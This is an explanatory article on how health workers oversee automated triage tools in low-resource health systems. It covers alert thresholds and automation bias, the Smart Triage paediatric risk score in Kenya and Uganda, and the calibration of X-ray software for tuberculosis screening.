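# Human oversight of automated clinical triage in low-resource health systems: who acts on an AI risk score and with what training

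## Risk scores, alerts and the health workers who receive them

Automated clinical triage uses software to sort patients by how urgently they need care, or by whether they need referral to a higher-level facility. The software takes in measurements, answers to questions, an X-ray or a health worker's notes, and returns a risk score, which is a number or category that estimates the chance of a bad outcome or of a disease. Health services in parts of Africa, South Asia and Latin America now use or test such systems in clinics and villages that have few doctors or none. Human oversight here means that a person can look at the output, judge it and choose a different action. Who that person is and what they are allowed to do vary widely.

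A mother might bring a two-year-old with a fever to a rural health centre where one nurse is on duty. The nurse clips a pulse oximeter (a sensor that reads blood oxygen through the skin) to the child's finger, counts breaths for a minute and types the numbers into a tablet, which shows a red screen for high risk. The child looks tired to her but not desperately ill. The nearest doctor is two hours away by road, and thirty people are waiting outside. She can send the child to hospital, start treatment, watch for an hour, or decide that the score is wrong. In a village, the same red screen might reach a neighbour with six weeks of training and no medicines, who can only tell the family to go to a health facility.

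### The people on duty

Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 doctors per 10,000 people in 2023, compared with 36.5 in high-income countries, according to *Measuring the composition and availability of human resources for health by sex* (GBD 2023 Human Resources for Health Collaborators, 2026). The collaborators estimate that the region would need about 2.5 million more doctors to reach 23.8 per 10,000, the lowest density associated with a moderate level of health coverage. They describe this gap as aspirational.

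Training more people will not by itself end the shortage of health workers in WHO's African region. WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) reports that the region has 46% of the health workers it needs, yet some 943,000 trained workers there had no job in 2024. Quality of care is a separate problem. By WHO's figures, health workers in the region correctly diagnose about 62% of cases and give appropriate treatment in 40% of those, so only about one patient in four gets both a correct diagnosis and appropriate treatment. This is a reason to use software that checks health workers' decisions as well as software that sorts the queue.

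In Kenya, for example, training differs by cadre, or category of health worker. Doctors study for six years and then intern for twelve months, according to *The status and future of emergency care in the Republic of Kenya*. Clinical officers take a three-year diploma or a four-year degree, followed by a one-year internship. Nurses train for two and a half years for the basic diploma, three and a half years to become registered nurses, or four years plus an internship for the degree.

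Clinical officers and nurses differ from doctors less in authority than in training. Clinical officers diagnose and prescribe without a doctor present, and *Assessing mental health literacy of primary health care workers in Kenya* describes registered nurses doing the same for common illnesses. Kenya could hardly manage otherwise, since it has about 200 family physicians for more than 54 million people (Linley, 2024, *Family Health Clinical Officers*).

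A community health worker (CHW) is a lay person with weeks or months of training who gives basic care in their own community. In India, CHWs are called ASHAs. Some CHWs may treat a short list of conditions, while others may only refer patients. Sub-Saharan Africa has 10.1 CHWs and 14.5 nurses per 10,000 people, but the mix varies by country. Kenya has 18.5 CHWs, 20.6 nurses and 3.0 doctors per 10,000, while Uganda has 4.7 CHWs, 12.5 nurses and 2.6 doctors. These are rough estimates (the uncertainty interval for Kenya's doctors runs from 1.3 to 6.6), and the Global Burden of Disease collaborators warn that CHWs' roles differ dramatically between countries.

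Job titles also do not transfer well between countries. Kenya and Uganda have clinical officers and South Africa has a similar cadre, clinical associates, but Nigeria had not yet introduced one when *Roles of medical, nursing and clinical specialists in selected African health systems* compared the four countries. Nigerian primary care relies on community health officers and the community health extension workers they supervise. *Curriculum and training needs of mid-level health workers in Africa* reports that these two groups make up 42% of primary care staff, compared with 8% for nurses. Software built for Kenyan clinical officers therefore has no exactly equivalent user in Nigeria.

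### From a measurement to an alert

An alert is a message that a health worker sees when a score or a check crosses a set threshold. A model processes the inputs, the system compares the result with the threshold, and a display shows any alert to the health worker.

In a clinic, a nurse usually collects the inputs, which are measurements, answers to questions or photographs. Her errors can affect the score, as when a loose finger sensor gives a falsely low oxygen reading, which pushes the score up. The model turns the inputs into one number or category, and the software compares this result with the threshold, the cut-off above which a score triggers an alert, a test or a referral. Data can show how many sick people each possible threshold would miss and how many well people it would send on long journeys, but someone has to decide how much of each is tolerable.

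An alert can appear as a colour, a pop-up or a text message, and the format can affect whether health workers notice it. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some had failed to notice alerts, mostly passive ones that stay on the screen as an icon until someone looks. The recipient may not be the person who took the measurements, and an alert sent to a supervisor in the next town is useful only if the supervisor responds.

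Clinical decision support is software that gives a health worker advice about a particular patient. The kind of model it uses limits how much the worker can check.

In a fixed-rule tool, a programmer writes a guideline as if-then statements, such as "if oxygen saturation is below 90%, refer". A nurse can read the rule and see why it applied. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in Kenyan clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues write that such tools have helped clinics follow protocols, but that rigid logic, heavy data entry and a poor fit with the working day have limited them.

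A regression score gives each input a weight, which statisticians estimate from the records of past patients. In the common logistic form, risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, the x's are the measurements, b₀ is a constant and the other b's are the weights. A slightly fast pulse and a slightly low oxygen reading, neither alarming alone, can add up to a high risk. A nurse can see which inputs count, but the calculation is too hard to do mentally.

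Image software in this field, mostly for chest X-rays, is a neural network trained on large sets of labelled images. It returns a number and sometimes marks a suspicious area. No one can tell from a list of weights why it gave a particular number.

Large language models are trained on vast amounts of text and respond in text, so they can take a health worker's notes as written. Agweyu and colleagues see this as their advantage over rule-based tools, but worry that most of the training text comes from rich countries' health systems and that the models sometimes produce false information. A language model also has no built-in alert threshold that designers can adjust. They have to instruct it to grade its own comments, then check how often each grade is right. AI Consult, the system in the Kenyan trial, used traffic-light colours as grades.

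### One score, two thresholds

How far anyone should trust an alert depends on the software's sensitivity and specificity, and on how common the illness is among the patients. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom the alert goes off, and specificity is the share of patients without the illness for whom it stays off.

Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 50 are critically ill. At a threshold where sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, the alert goes off for 40 of the 50 and for 190 of the other 950. If a higher threshold lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 95%, the alert goes off for 30 of the critically ill patients and about 48 of the others.

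| | Lower threshold (80% / 80%) | Higher threshold (60% / 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Critically ill, alert | 40 | 30 |
| Critically ill, no alert | 10 | 20 |
| Not critically ill, alert | 190 | about 48 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 17% | 39% |
| Alerts per 100 patients | 23 | about 8 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It equals sensitivity × p divided by (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)), where p is the prevalence, or the share of patients who are ill. The effect of prevalence is easy to overlook. When a score has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, half its alerts are correct in a referral ward where 200 of 1,000 patients are critically ill (160 true, 160 false), but only about 4% are correct in a village where 10 in 1,000 are (8 true, 198 false). A positive predictive value measured at a teaching hospital is therefore of very little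 use to a village worker.

The child's chance of being critically ill is 5% before the red screen and 17% after it, so this isn't obviously a bad alert. Whether it is worth having depends on how much time and resources a second look takes.

For a nurse who sees 100 patients in a shift, the lower threshold produces 23 alerts, four of them correct and 19 false. One critically ill patient gets no alert. If a proper second look takes ten minutes, the checks take nearly four hours, and she needs to check the last patient as carefully as the first. The higher threshold cuts this to about eight alerts and 80 minutes, but two critically ill patients get no alert. The hard part of her job is then to keep examining the 92 patients without alerts.

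### Trusting too much and ignoring too much

Automation bias does damage among the 92. Automation bias, or over-reliance, means using automated advice instead of looking and thinking. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of error and reports both among medical students in a simulation. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the nurse sends a well child on a two-hour journey because the screen was red. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools, and describes an experiment in which people corrected a wrong suggestion less often when the correction took extra effort. For the nurse, the correction may mean repeating an examination while thirty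 people wait.

Alert fatigue is the habit of ignoring alerts, including correct ones, because too many have been unhelpful. *Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026), an editorial in a nursing journal, describes a hospital where a nurse who has seen dozens of false sepsis warnings dismisses the next one by reflex, while a novice delays reporting a patient's decline because the system flagged nothing. Limongi treats these failures as two forms of the same problem, which seems right. The alert threshold strongly influences which one a clinic gets.

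Lowering the alert threshold produces more false alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, followed 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York through more than a million reminders. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. The number of patients made no difference, and newly launched reminders did not lose their effect over time, so clutter and repetition seem more likely causes than tiredness. The evidence on nurses is thinner. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study in British hospitals in which nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those with fewer than 10. The two thresholds in the example give 23 and 8 alerts,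 on either side of that gap, but a one-off survey of self-reports cannot establish that the alerts caused the difference.

Raising the threshold makes alerts rarer and more believable. It also makes the absence of an alert more believable, even though one in 46 patients without an alert is now critically ill, compared with one in 77 before. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a machine's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. Over-reliance is reportedly strongest when the machine's result is "normal".

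Fatigue can also cancel the benefit of the lower threshold. Suppose the nurse acts on a share *a* of correct alerts at the lower threshold and a share *b* at the higher one. Leaving aside patients she would have found unaided, she reaches 40*a* critically ill patients at the lower threshold and 30*b* at the higher one, so the lower threshold helps more only if *a* is above three quarters of *b*. For example, if she acts on 90% of correct alerts when she receives eight alerts a shift, she must act on at least 68% when she receives 23 for the lower threshold to help more.

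A count of ignored alerts cannot show any of this. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override can reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. At the lower threshold, a nurse with perfect judgement would override 83% of her alerts.

### Where the person stands

The value of the nurse's judgement depends on what happens if she does nothing and on what she is allowed to change. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, use the standard policy labels: a human "in the loop" takes part in the decisions, a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in, and a human "in command" has final authority over the system. These labels are a little imprecise for a clinic. Four arrangements cover most of what health services do.

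A nurse or clinical officer may have to approve each alert before the patient is moved, which is the strict sense of "human in the loop". The approver can stop false alerts, but true alerts are delayed when the approver is busy or absent.

Alternatively, the output may take effect unless a person overrides it. For example, a red score moves a child to the front of the queue, and the nurse may move the child back. A nurse who does nothing follows the software, so an error of commission can occur without anyone making a decision. The override must be easy to use, and the nurse must have the authority to use it. Limongi argues that nurses learn to agree with a system that requires a written reason for every disagreement. Kandikatla and Radeljić hold that overseers need authority as well as training, and they pass on a warning about the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to the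 system takes the blame for its failures.

Under a third arrangement, a child goes to hospital if either the nurse is worried or the score is high, so the software can add a referral but can't overrule the nurse's decision to make one.

The number of patients sent to hospital depends heavily on how the nurse's judgment is combined with the score. Suppose the software uses the lower threshold, and the nurse, unaided, would identify 60% of the critically ill and wrongly flag 10% of the others, with her errors independent of the software's. If patients go to hospital only when the score is high and she agrees, 24 of the 50 critically ill patients go, along with 19 others. If either is enough, 46 go, along with 266 others, and few district hospitals could admit 312 of every 1,000 clinic patients. The assumption that the errors are independent is shaky. If the nurse simply copies the software's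 assessment, both rules send the same patients the software would flag alone, 40 critically ill and 190 others. Having her record her own opinion before she sees the score would help keep her judgment independent.

In the last arrangement, no person reads the case. In some tuberculosis screening, software scores the X-ray and everyone above a threshold gets a laboratory test. A false alert leads to one unnecessary test, but a patient with tuberculosis who scores below the threshold goes home without a nurse having had a chance to notice. The only oversight comes from whoever sets the threshold, usually a programme manager who never meets the patients. That manager can use local data to choose the threshold by first running the software in silent mode, which means logging its output on real patients without showing it to the health workers, and then following up enough of the patients to count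 how many each threshold would have missed.

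## Smart Triage: a risk score for sick children in Kenyan and Ugandan hospitals

Smart Triage sorts sick children as they arrive at a hospital's outpatient department. Researchers at the University of British Columbia built it with colleagues in Uganda and Kenya, where hospitals often see children in order of arrival even if one has sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. The software combines fixed rules with a regression score. Nurses take the measurements, and clinicians see the result and decide on treatment.

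### From the triage desk to the treatment room

Ansermino, Pillay and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Smart Triage combined with a quality improvement program for children*, describe the route a child takes at Mbagathi County Hospital in Nairobi and Jinja Regional Referral Hospital in eastern Uganda. The hospital's triage nurse opens an app on a tablet and checks for danger signs. One danger sign, or one vital sign far from normal, can make the child an emergency whatever the score. The score itself needs nine items, which Mawji, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Smart triage*, chose from 63 candidates:

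- age
- temperature
- heart rate
- oxygen saturation
- mid-upper-arm circumference, which is small in malnourished children
- difficulty breathing
- swelling (oedema) of the feet, knees or face
- pallor of the palms, mouth or eyelids
- whether the parent thinks the child needs admission because the illness is worse than earlier ones

A pulse oximeter plugged into the tablet measures heart rate and oxygen saturation. The app then classifies the child as emergency, priority or non-urgent, and the parent gets a red, yellow or green lanyard with a Bluetooth beacon on it. Clinicians see the waiting children on a dashboard, with the most urgent first. When a nurse gives a treatment, they press a button on the child's beacon and another on the beacon for that treatment, and the system records the time.

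Staff don't have to follow the ranking. In the first version of the platform, a nurse could take an unconscious child straight to the treatment room without opening the app.

### A prediction of what clinicians will do

The model is a logistic regression of the kind described earlier, with

z = −32.888 + 0.252 × √(age in months) + 0.016 × heart rate + 0.819 × temperature − 0.022 × arm circumference in mm + 0.048 × *s* + 1.793 (parent concerned) + 1.012 (difficulty breathing) + 1.814 (oedema) + 1.506 (pallor).

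Here *s* is a transformed oxygen saturation, 70.103 × log₁₀(101.687 − saturation) − 55.833, which rises as saturation falls. The risk is 25% for a two-year-old with a temperature of 38°C, a heart rate of 150, an arm circumference of 140 mm and a saturation of 95%, who is not pale, swollen or short of breath. It rises to 66% if the mother says that her child needs admission. Mawji and colleagues set the thresholds at 8% and 40%, so her answer moves the child from priority to emergency.

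That risk is the chance that a clinician will admit the child. Deaths would have been a better measure of illness, but only 11 of the 1,612 children in the Jinja study died, far too few to train a model on. Mawji and colleagues instead counted a child as seriously ill if clinicians kept the child in hospital for at least 24 hours, or sent the child home but the child was admitted within 48 hours. The second rule includes some of the children clinicians sent home by mistake, but it left out two who went home and died. The model had scored both as emergencies, and the study counted those scores as false alarms.

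A model trained on admissions reflects local admission practices as well as signs of illness. The odds of admission are six times higher when a parent is worried. Mawji and colleagues suggest that parents may well recognise serious illness, but clinicians may also be more willing to admit a child whose mother insists. Admission rates also differ widely between hospitals, which caused problems when the model was applied in Kenya.

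### Recalibration in Kenya

*External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model* (Kigo, Kamau and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on data from Mbagathi, which admitted 9% of children, and Kiambu County Referral Hospital, which admitted under 5%. Jinja had admitted 23% in the original study. The model still ranked children well. Given one child who was admitted and one who was not, it gave the admitted child the higher score 83% of the time at Mbagathi and 78% at Kiambu, compared with 86% at Jinja. But the risks it predicted were much too high. Kigo and colleagues attribute this to the lower admission rates and to the rarity of pallor, a common effect of malaria, in an area with no local malaria transmission.

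Kigo and colleagues corrected the model by changing only its constant, from −32.888 to −34.393 at Mbagathi. This cuts every child's predicted odds of admission by 78%, and the two-year-old's 25% becomes 7%. The order of the queue stays the same, but under the old thresholds far too few children would count as emergencies, so they also chose new thresholds of 2.6% and 13%. The 13% threshold is nearly equivalent to the old 40%, so the emergency group hardly changed. The lower threshold became stricter, which moved about 280 of the 2,539 children from priority to non-urgent. The number of non-urgent children whom clinicians went on to admit rose from 17 to 23.

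The same category also means something different at each hospital. Clinicians admitted 70% of the "emergency" children at Jinja and 30% at Mbagathi, a difference that a nurse moving from one to the other would need to know about.

A new constant was not enough to correct the model for newborns. Zhang, Wiens and colleagues (2024), in *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group*, found that it ranked babies under a month old little better than chance (62%, against 50% for a coin toss). They re-estimated all the weights for this group and reached 83%, but they used only a few hundred babies and did not test the new version on fresh data.

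### Training, and the comparison with ETAT

The standard alternative is Emergency Triage Assessment and Treatment (ETAT), a World Health Organization guideline with its own training course. Nurses learn to check a child's airway, breathing, circulation, consciousness and hydration, and to sort children into the same three categories. Zhang and colleagues write that ETAT requires clinical knowledge, a lot of memorising and repeated training, which is hard to sustain where there are many patients and staff turnover is high. Mark Ansermino says in BC Children's Hospital Research Institute's *Smart Triage program supports children's health in Uganda and Kenya* that many facilities do not use ETAT, though he leads the Smart Triage research and so has a stake in the comparison.

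Smart Triage still relies on ETAT for most of its emergency rules. Kamau, Kigo and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between the Smart Triage model and the Emergency Triage Assessment*, applied both systems to 5,618 children at the two Kenyan hospitals, 49 of whom died. ETAT classed 25 of the 49 as emergencies. The regression score on its own also classed 25 of them as emergencies, but it put 14% of all children in that category, compared with 9% for ETAT. The score and the rules together caught 39 of the deaths but classed 21% of all children as emergencies. On this evidence, the regression is no better than a checklist at finding the children who will die, and its value is in being used alongside one.

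The developers say that nurses can use Smart Triage with minimal training. *Smart triage* (Mawji, Li and colleagues, 2020), the protocol for the later trial, planned 60-minute sessions in which 15 health workers would enter invented patients into the app and comment on it. In the trial, staff learned about sepsis, the platform and quality improvement from colleagues who had taken the training first. Ansermino and colleagues do not report how many hours this took.

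The fullest account comes from Holy Innocents Children's Hospital, a private non-profit hospital in Mbarara, Uganda. *Improving pediatric care in Uganda with a digital platform* (Goertzen, Pillay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29 staff attended an introductory meeting. Nine of them, including one physician and six nurses, then trained for three hours a day over three days, chiefly in quality improvement. Refresher sessions followed twice a year, and new staff received a separate orientation. The app calculates the risk score, but staff still have to recognise signs such as pallor. After a year the team decided that nurses and clinical officers also needed teaching in how to examine children, and ran a workshop on it.

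Staff turnover is also a problem for Smart Triage. Ansermino and colleagues report that planned staff rotations significantly affected how well staff kept up triage. So although the app spares nurses the memorising, hospitals still have to keep training new people. None of these studies compared nurses trained in Smart Triage with nurses trained in ETAT.

### The first test, in Mbarara

The platform's first trial was also at Holy Innocents, with an older algorithm that used two earlier risk scores. *Evaluation of a digital triage platform in Uganda* (Lee, Dunsmuir and colleagues, 2020) compared 11 weeks before the launch with 11 weeks after it. The median wait from triage to intravenous antibiotics fell from 51 to 44 minutes.

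The wait fell most for emergency cases, from 50 minutes to 9.5, but the groups before and after the launch are not comparable, because nurses labelled 32 children as emergencies before it and the software labelled 215 afterwards. For priority children who received antibiotics, the wait rose from 26.5 minutes to 47.5. Once Lee and colleagues adjusted for the existing trend, neither the immediate drop nor the change in slope was statistically significant.

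They also measured how often staff followed the ranking, which few such studies do. When more than one child was waiting, staff took the child the software ranked next in 78% of emergency cases and 40% of priority cases. The hospital had no procedure to enforce the order. Some departures may have been good judgement, for instance if a child's fever had come down after medicine in the triage room, which the software did not record. Others may have come from the old habit of first come, first served. The figures can't separate the two, so the 40% does not measure how well the nurses oversaw the software.

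### Four hospitals, 2020 to 2022

Ansermino and colleagues tested the nine-predictor version at Mbagathi and Jinja, with Kiambu and Gulu Regional Referral Hospital in northern Uganda as controls. They used an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the trend after it. The main outcome was the time from arrival to intravenous antimicrobials (infection-fighting drugs given into a vein) among the children who received them.

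In Kenya, the fitted median wait at Mbagathi fell by 57% over the implementation period, from 171 minutes to 73, while Kiambu's rose from 239 to 289. The 57% drop overstates Mbagathi's improvement because the wait there had already come down to about 97 minutes before the launch, then jumped by 74 minutes at the launch, which fell in the December holidays, a time of staff shortages. Measured from the end of the baseline period, the wait fell by about 24 minutes. The plain median for the whole period did not improve.

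The Ugandan hospitals had no lasting gain, even in the trend. The fitted median went from 234 to 246 minutes at Jinja and from 222 to 209 at Gulu. The medians for whole periods and the other outcomes were as follows.

| Hospital and period | Minutes to antimicrobials: all | Emergency | Priority | Admitted | Given antimicrobials | Deaths within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mbagathi, before | 115 | 119 | 108 | 8.9% | 7.6% | 29 of 2,856 |
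| Mbagathi, with Smart Triage | 123 | 101 | 169 | 4.8% | 4.0% | 10 of 3,428 |
| Kiambu (control), before | 239 | 196 | 303 | 4.7% | 2.9% | 11 of 2,520 |
| Kiambu (control), same period | 261 | 262 | 258 | 4.7% | 2.9% | 10 of 3,177 |
| Jinja, before | 255 | 244 | 257 | 23.2% | 20.9% | 11 of 1,408 |
| Jinja, with Smart Triage | 239 | 202 | 266 | 15.1% | 14.1% | 4 of 1,903 |
| Gulu (control), same period | 212 | 195 | 220 | 7.3% | 6.9% | 2 of 2,855 |

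Ansermino and colleagues attribute the Ugandan result to COVID-19, a short study and scarce resources. COVID-19 explains less than one might expect, because Uganda's curfew, from April 2020 to December 2021, covered the baseline as well as much of the implementation period, and Gulu did not slow down under the same national rules. A longer study might have helped, but Jinja's trend was flat, with no sign of slow improvement.

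Scarce resources are the most convincing of the three explanations. Drug stock-outs and staff shortages were the main barriers reported at both hospitals, and some families could not pay for the drugs. A red lanyard does little for a child if the pharmacy has run out of the drugs the child needs. But Mbagathi had shortages too, so scarcity cannot fully explain why the two hospitals differed.

### Fewer admissions and fewer deaths

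Admissions and antimicrobial use fell by almost half at Mbagathi and by about a third at Jinja, but did not change at Kiambu. Ansermino and colleagues suggest that clinicians relied less on personal preference once staff triaged nearly every child by the same criteria. A green lanyard may instead have reassured clinicians who would otherwise have admitted the child, which would be over-reliance if the child was seriously ill. Readmissions did not rise at either hospital, so there is no sign of this, though follow-up stopped after seven days. The children may also have been less ill than those in the baseline period.

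The fall in admissions probably made the score miscalibrated again. Kigo and colleagues had tuned it to a hospital that admitted 9% of children, but Mbagathi now admitted fewer than 5%.

The paper reports that deaths fell by 75% at Jinja and 25% at Mbagathi. The Mbagathi figure is a mistake. The counts in the table above give a fall of 71%, which matches the paper's odds ratio of 0.29. The published table seems to swap the baseline percentages for Mbagathi and Kiambu, and the 25% comes from the wrong baseline.

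Neither fall in deaths is good evidence that Smart Triage saves lives. The Jinja figure is based on 15 deaths. Mbagathi started with more than twice Kiambu's death rate and ended level with it, which could happen if the baseline months were unusually bad. The analysis did not adjust for how ill the children were. Gulu has no baseline, so nobody knows whether deaths were falling there as well. Deaths fell at Jinja even though treatment was no faster overall, which does not support the idea that Smart Triage prevents deaths by speeding up treatment. Ansermino and colleagues also advise caution because deaths and admissions were secondary outcomes.

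### The score and the quality-improvement programme

At Mbagathi and Jinja, the software came with a quality-improvement programme in which staff tried to find and remove causes of delay. They received weekly reports on waiting times, set aside benches for emergency cases and reorganised the queues. Jinja also installed an emergency drug cabinet that staff could open after hours. No hospital had only one of the two interventions, software or programme, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

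Measurement alone may have shortened the wait considerably. During the baseline period, before the software or the programme began, the wait fell by 37% at Mbagathi and 44% at Kiambu. The main change in that period was the presence of the research team, including timekeepers who recorded when each child received treatment.

The clearest sign that clinicians acted on the categories is the gap in waiting times that opened between emergency and priority children. Better drug supplies should speed up treatment for everyone, whereas a ranking should speed it up for emergencies and delay it for the children behind them. Before Smart Triage, emergency and priority children waited about equally long at Mbagathi and at Jinja. Afterwards, emergency children waited more than an hour less than priority children at both hospitals, and no such gap opened at Kiambu. Lee and colleagues had seen the same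 shift in Mbarara. However, the changes at Mbagathi are small enough to be due to chance, and the separate benches would have shifted waiting times in the same direction.

### Use after the trials

The longest record is from Holy Innocents, where Goertzen and colleagues followed five years of use up to October 2023. From July 2022, staff triaged at least 90% of outpatient children with the app. Most of the rest needed immediate resuscitation or came at night. The median time to antimicrobials fell from 78 to 54 minutes, or about 0.4 minutes a month, and the death rate among admitted children fell from 5.1% to 2.6%. Over the same years, the hospital went from two to four nurses per shift, added two doctors, secured its drug supply and began to give the first dose before a child went to the ward. Goertzen and colleagues doubt that Smart Triage alone explains the fall in deaths.

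The hospital eventually dropped the beacons and recorded treatment times in its electronic charts instead. Patients and health workers had worried about tracking and radio waves, and beacons went missing so often that security guards had to collect them at the gate.

BC Children's Hospital Research Institute reports that the hospitals in the trial still use Smart Triage, and that its researchers are working with Uganda's health ministry to build it into the national electronic record system. Gulu, formerly a control hospital, has also adopted it. *Exploring two-way text messages for post-discharge follow-up and quality improvement* describes how the hospital began sending automated text messages to families in June 2022. *Smart Triage + QI*, by Kissoon, Kasyaba and colleagues, describes a before-and-after study at four Ugandan hospitals, which again introduces the score and the quality-improvement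 programme together.

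## Tuberculosis screening in which software replaces the X-ray reader

In tuberculosis screening, software can read the chest X-ray so that no doctor needs to look at it, whereas Smart Triage ranks children whom a clinician will examine anyway. The X-ray software is a neural network of the kind described earlier and is usually called computer-aided detection (CAD).

A radiographer takes a digital X-ray, and the software returns an abnormality score from 0 to 100 or 0 to 1, depending on the product. People who score above a threshold give a sputum sample for a molecular test, usually Xpert, which detects the genetic material of tuberculosis bacteria. The score is not a probability, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of having tuberculosis.

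### WHO's recommendation

In 2021, WHO recommended that computer-aided detection (CAD) software "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over, wherever it recommends tuberculosis screening. This covers both screening of people who have not sought care and triage of patients who come to a clinic. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low.

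WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* explains how the guideline group reached its recommendation. The group compared the accuracy of three software products, each with its threshold set to catch 90% of confirmed tuberculosis, with that of human readers. Accuracy varied widely between settings for both software and readers, and the ranges overlapped so much that the group saw little difference between them. The group added that general practitioners with no radiology training read many X-rays in practice, so a comparison with skilled readers may understate the software's value. The recommendation applies only to frontal digital X-rays and to tuberculosis of the lungs.

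WHO approved six products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), which reproduces the announcement. WHO still does not recommend CAD for children under 15, and people who screen positive still need a confirmatory test before they start treatment.

The confirmatory test protects people from unnecessary treatment but not from a threshold that is too high, because those who score below the threshold take the test only if symptoms or a staff member's suspicion prompt it.

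### Choosing a threshold in Manila

WHO leaves the choice of threshold to the user, which may be a national programme or a single project, but a programme that keeps the default setting lets the vendor choose. *The rise of artificial intelligence reading of chest X-rays* warns that some sites lack the data and resources to choose their own threshold.

Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, describe how one project chose the score above which people were referred for testing. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran an X-ray truck in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Before the truck had computer-aided detection (CAD), its radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people (35%) for Xpert testing. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through the CAD product CAD4TB, ranked the scores and found that the 224th highest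 was 27. A threshold of 27 would therefore refer as many people as the radiologists had, though not necessarily the same people. The team started with a lower threshold, 25, to miss fewer cases.

The second limit was laboratory capacity. The laboratory could handle 30 CAD referrals a day, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them. In the first two weeks it referred 37.5%, and the team raised the threshold score to 28. Eight months later the team reviewed test results for people who had scored just above 28, found few cases, and raised the threshold to 32, which was still below the manufacturer's recommended 60.

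Among the people who scored at least 28 and gave sputum, 340 had tuberculosis and 1,878 did not. The sensitivity and specificity in the table come from the project's counts of how each threshold would have classified these people. At a threshold of 32, for example, 395 of the 1,878 people without tuberculosis would have avoided a test, giving a specificity of 21%.

| Threshold | Xpert tests | Cases found | Cases missed | Sensitivity | Specificity |
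|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | (baseline) | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 | 98% | 21% |
| 60 (manufacturer's) | 639 | 252 | 88 | 74% | 79% |

The manufacturer's threshold of 60 would have missed 26% of the tuberculosis cases. The paper's discussion gives 15.5%, which counts only the cases missed by raising the threshold from 50 to 60. Raising the threshold from 28 to 32 saved 57 tests for each case missed, whereas raising it further to 60 would have saved only about 15 tests for each additional case missed.

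Even the move to 32 is debatable. In *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening*, Harkare, Verjans and colleagues (2026) put the cost of an Xpert test at $10.51 in South Africa and Lesotho. At that price, 57 tests cost about $600, which is little compared with the $5,454 that screening there cost per case found. The Manila laboratory was also within its limit at 28. But fewer tests meant faster results, which mattered because people in the district often move away before anyone can reach them.

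The true number of missed cases is higher than the table suggests, by an unknown amount, because people who scored below the threshold gave sputum only if they had symptoms or a radiologist referred them. A full calibration study avoids this problem by testing everyone in a representative sample, or by testing a random share of the low scorers and giving their results extra statistical weight. Researchers can then calculate sensitivity and specificity at every threshold. Carnimeo and colleagues regard WHO's toolkit for such studies as the most rigorous method, but say it may take more time, money and research skill than some programmes have.

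*Beyond overall accuracy*, a narrative review by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), cites a survey in Lesotho in which the estimated prevalence of tuberculosis ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the analysis handled untested people.

### The same software in South Africa and Lesotho

The TB TRIAGE+ trial used the same version of CAD4TB as the Manila project. *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology alone and in combination* (Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial screened 20,023 adults between 2022 and 2024 in villages in Lesotho and three neighbourhoods in South Africa. Everyone had an X-ray, whether or not they had symptoms.

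The researchers had to reset their thresholds early in the trial because the scores depended heavily on the X-ray machine. They had no local calibration data, so they used data from earlier studies with similar machines. The data for the South African site came from a survey in Lesotho, and the data for the Lesotho site came from a study in South Africa. They set both thresholds with the aim of catching about 90% of cases.

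The software still flagged far more people in Lesotho (30.2%) than in South Africa (9.3%), which works out at 94 referrals for each case found in Lesotho and 21 in South Africa. Tuberculosis was somewhat rarer among the people screened in Lesotho, but not by enough to explain the difference. The Lesotho participants were also older, and more of them had worked as miners. Reither and colleagues conclude that a programme should borrow old X-ray data only if the machines are identical or the scores have a similar spread.

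A software update can have the same effect as a change of machine. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran X-rays from a screening project in Ho Chi Minh City through successive versions of one product. Chen and colleagues report that the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61 in one comparison. A programme that kept its old threshold would have seen specificity drop from 45.8% to 23.1%. For every 1,000 people without tuberculosis, that means 769 unnecessary tests instead of 542. A new threshold restored the intended 90% sensitivity, but specificity was not significantly better than with the old version. A manager who installs an update without checking its effect could therefore overload the laboratory within days.

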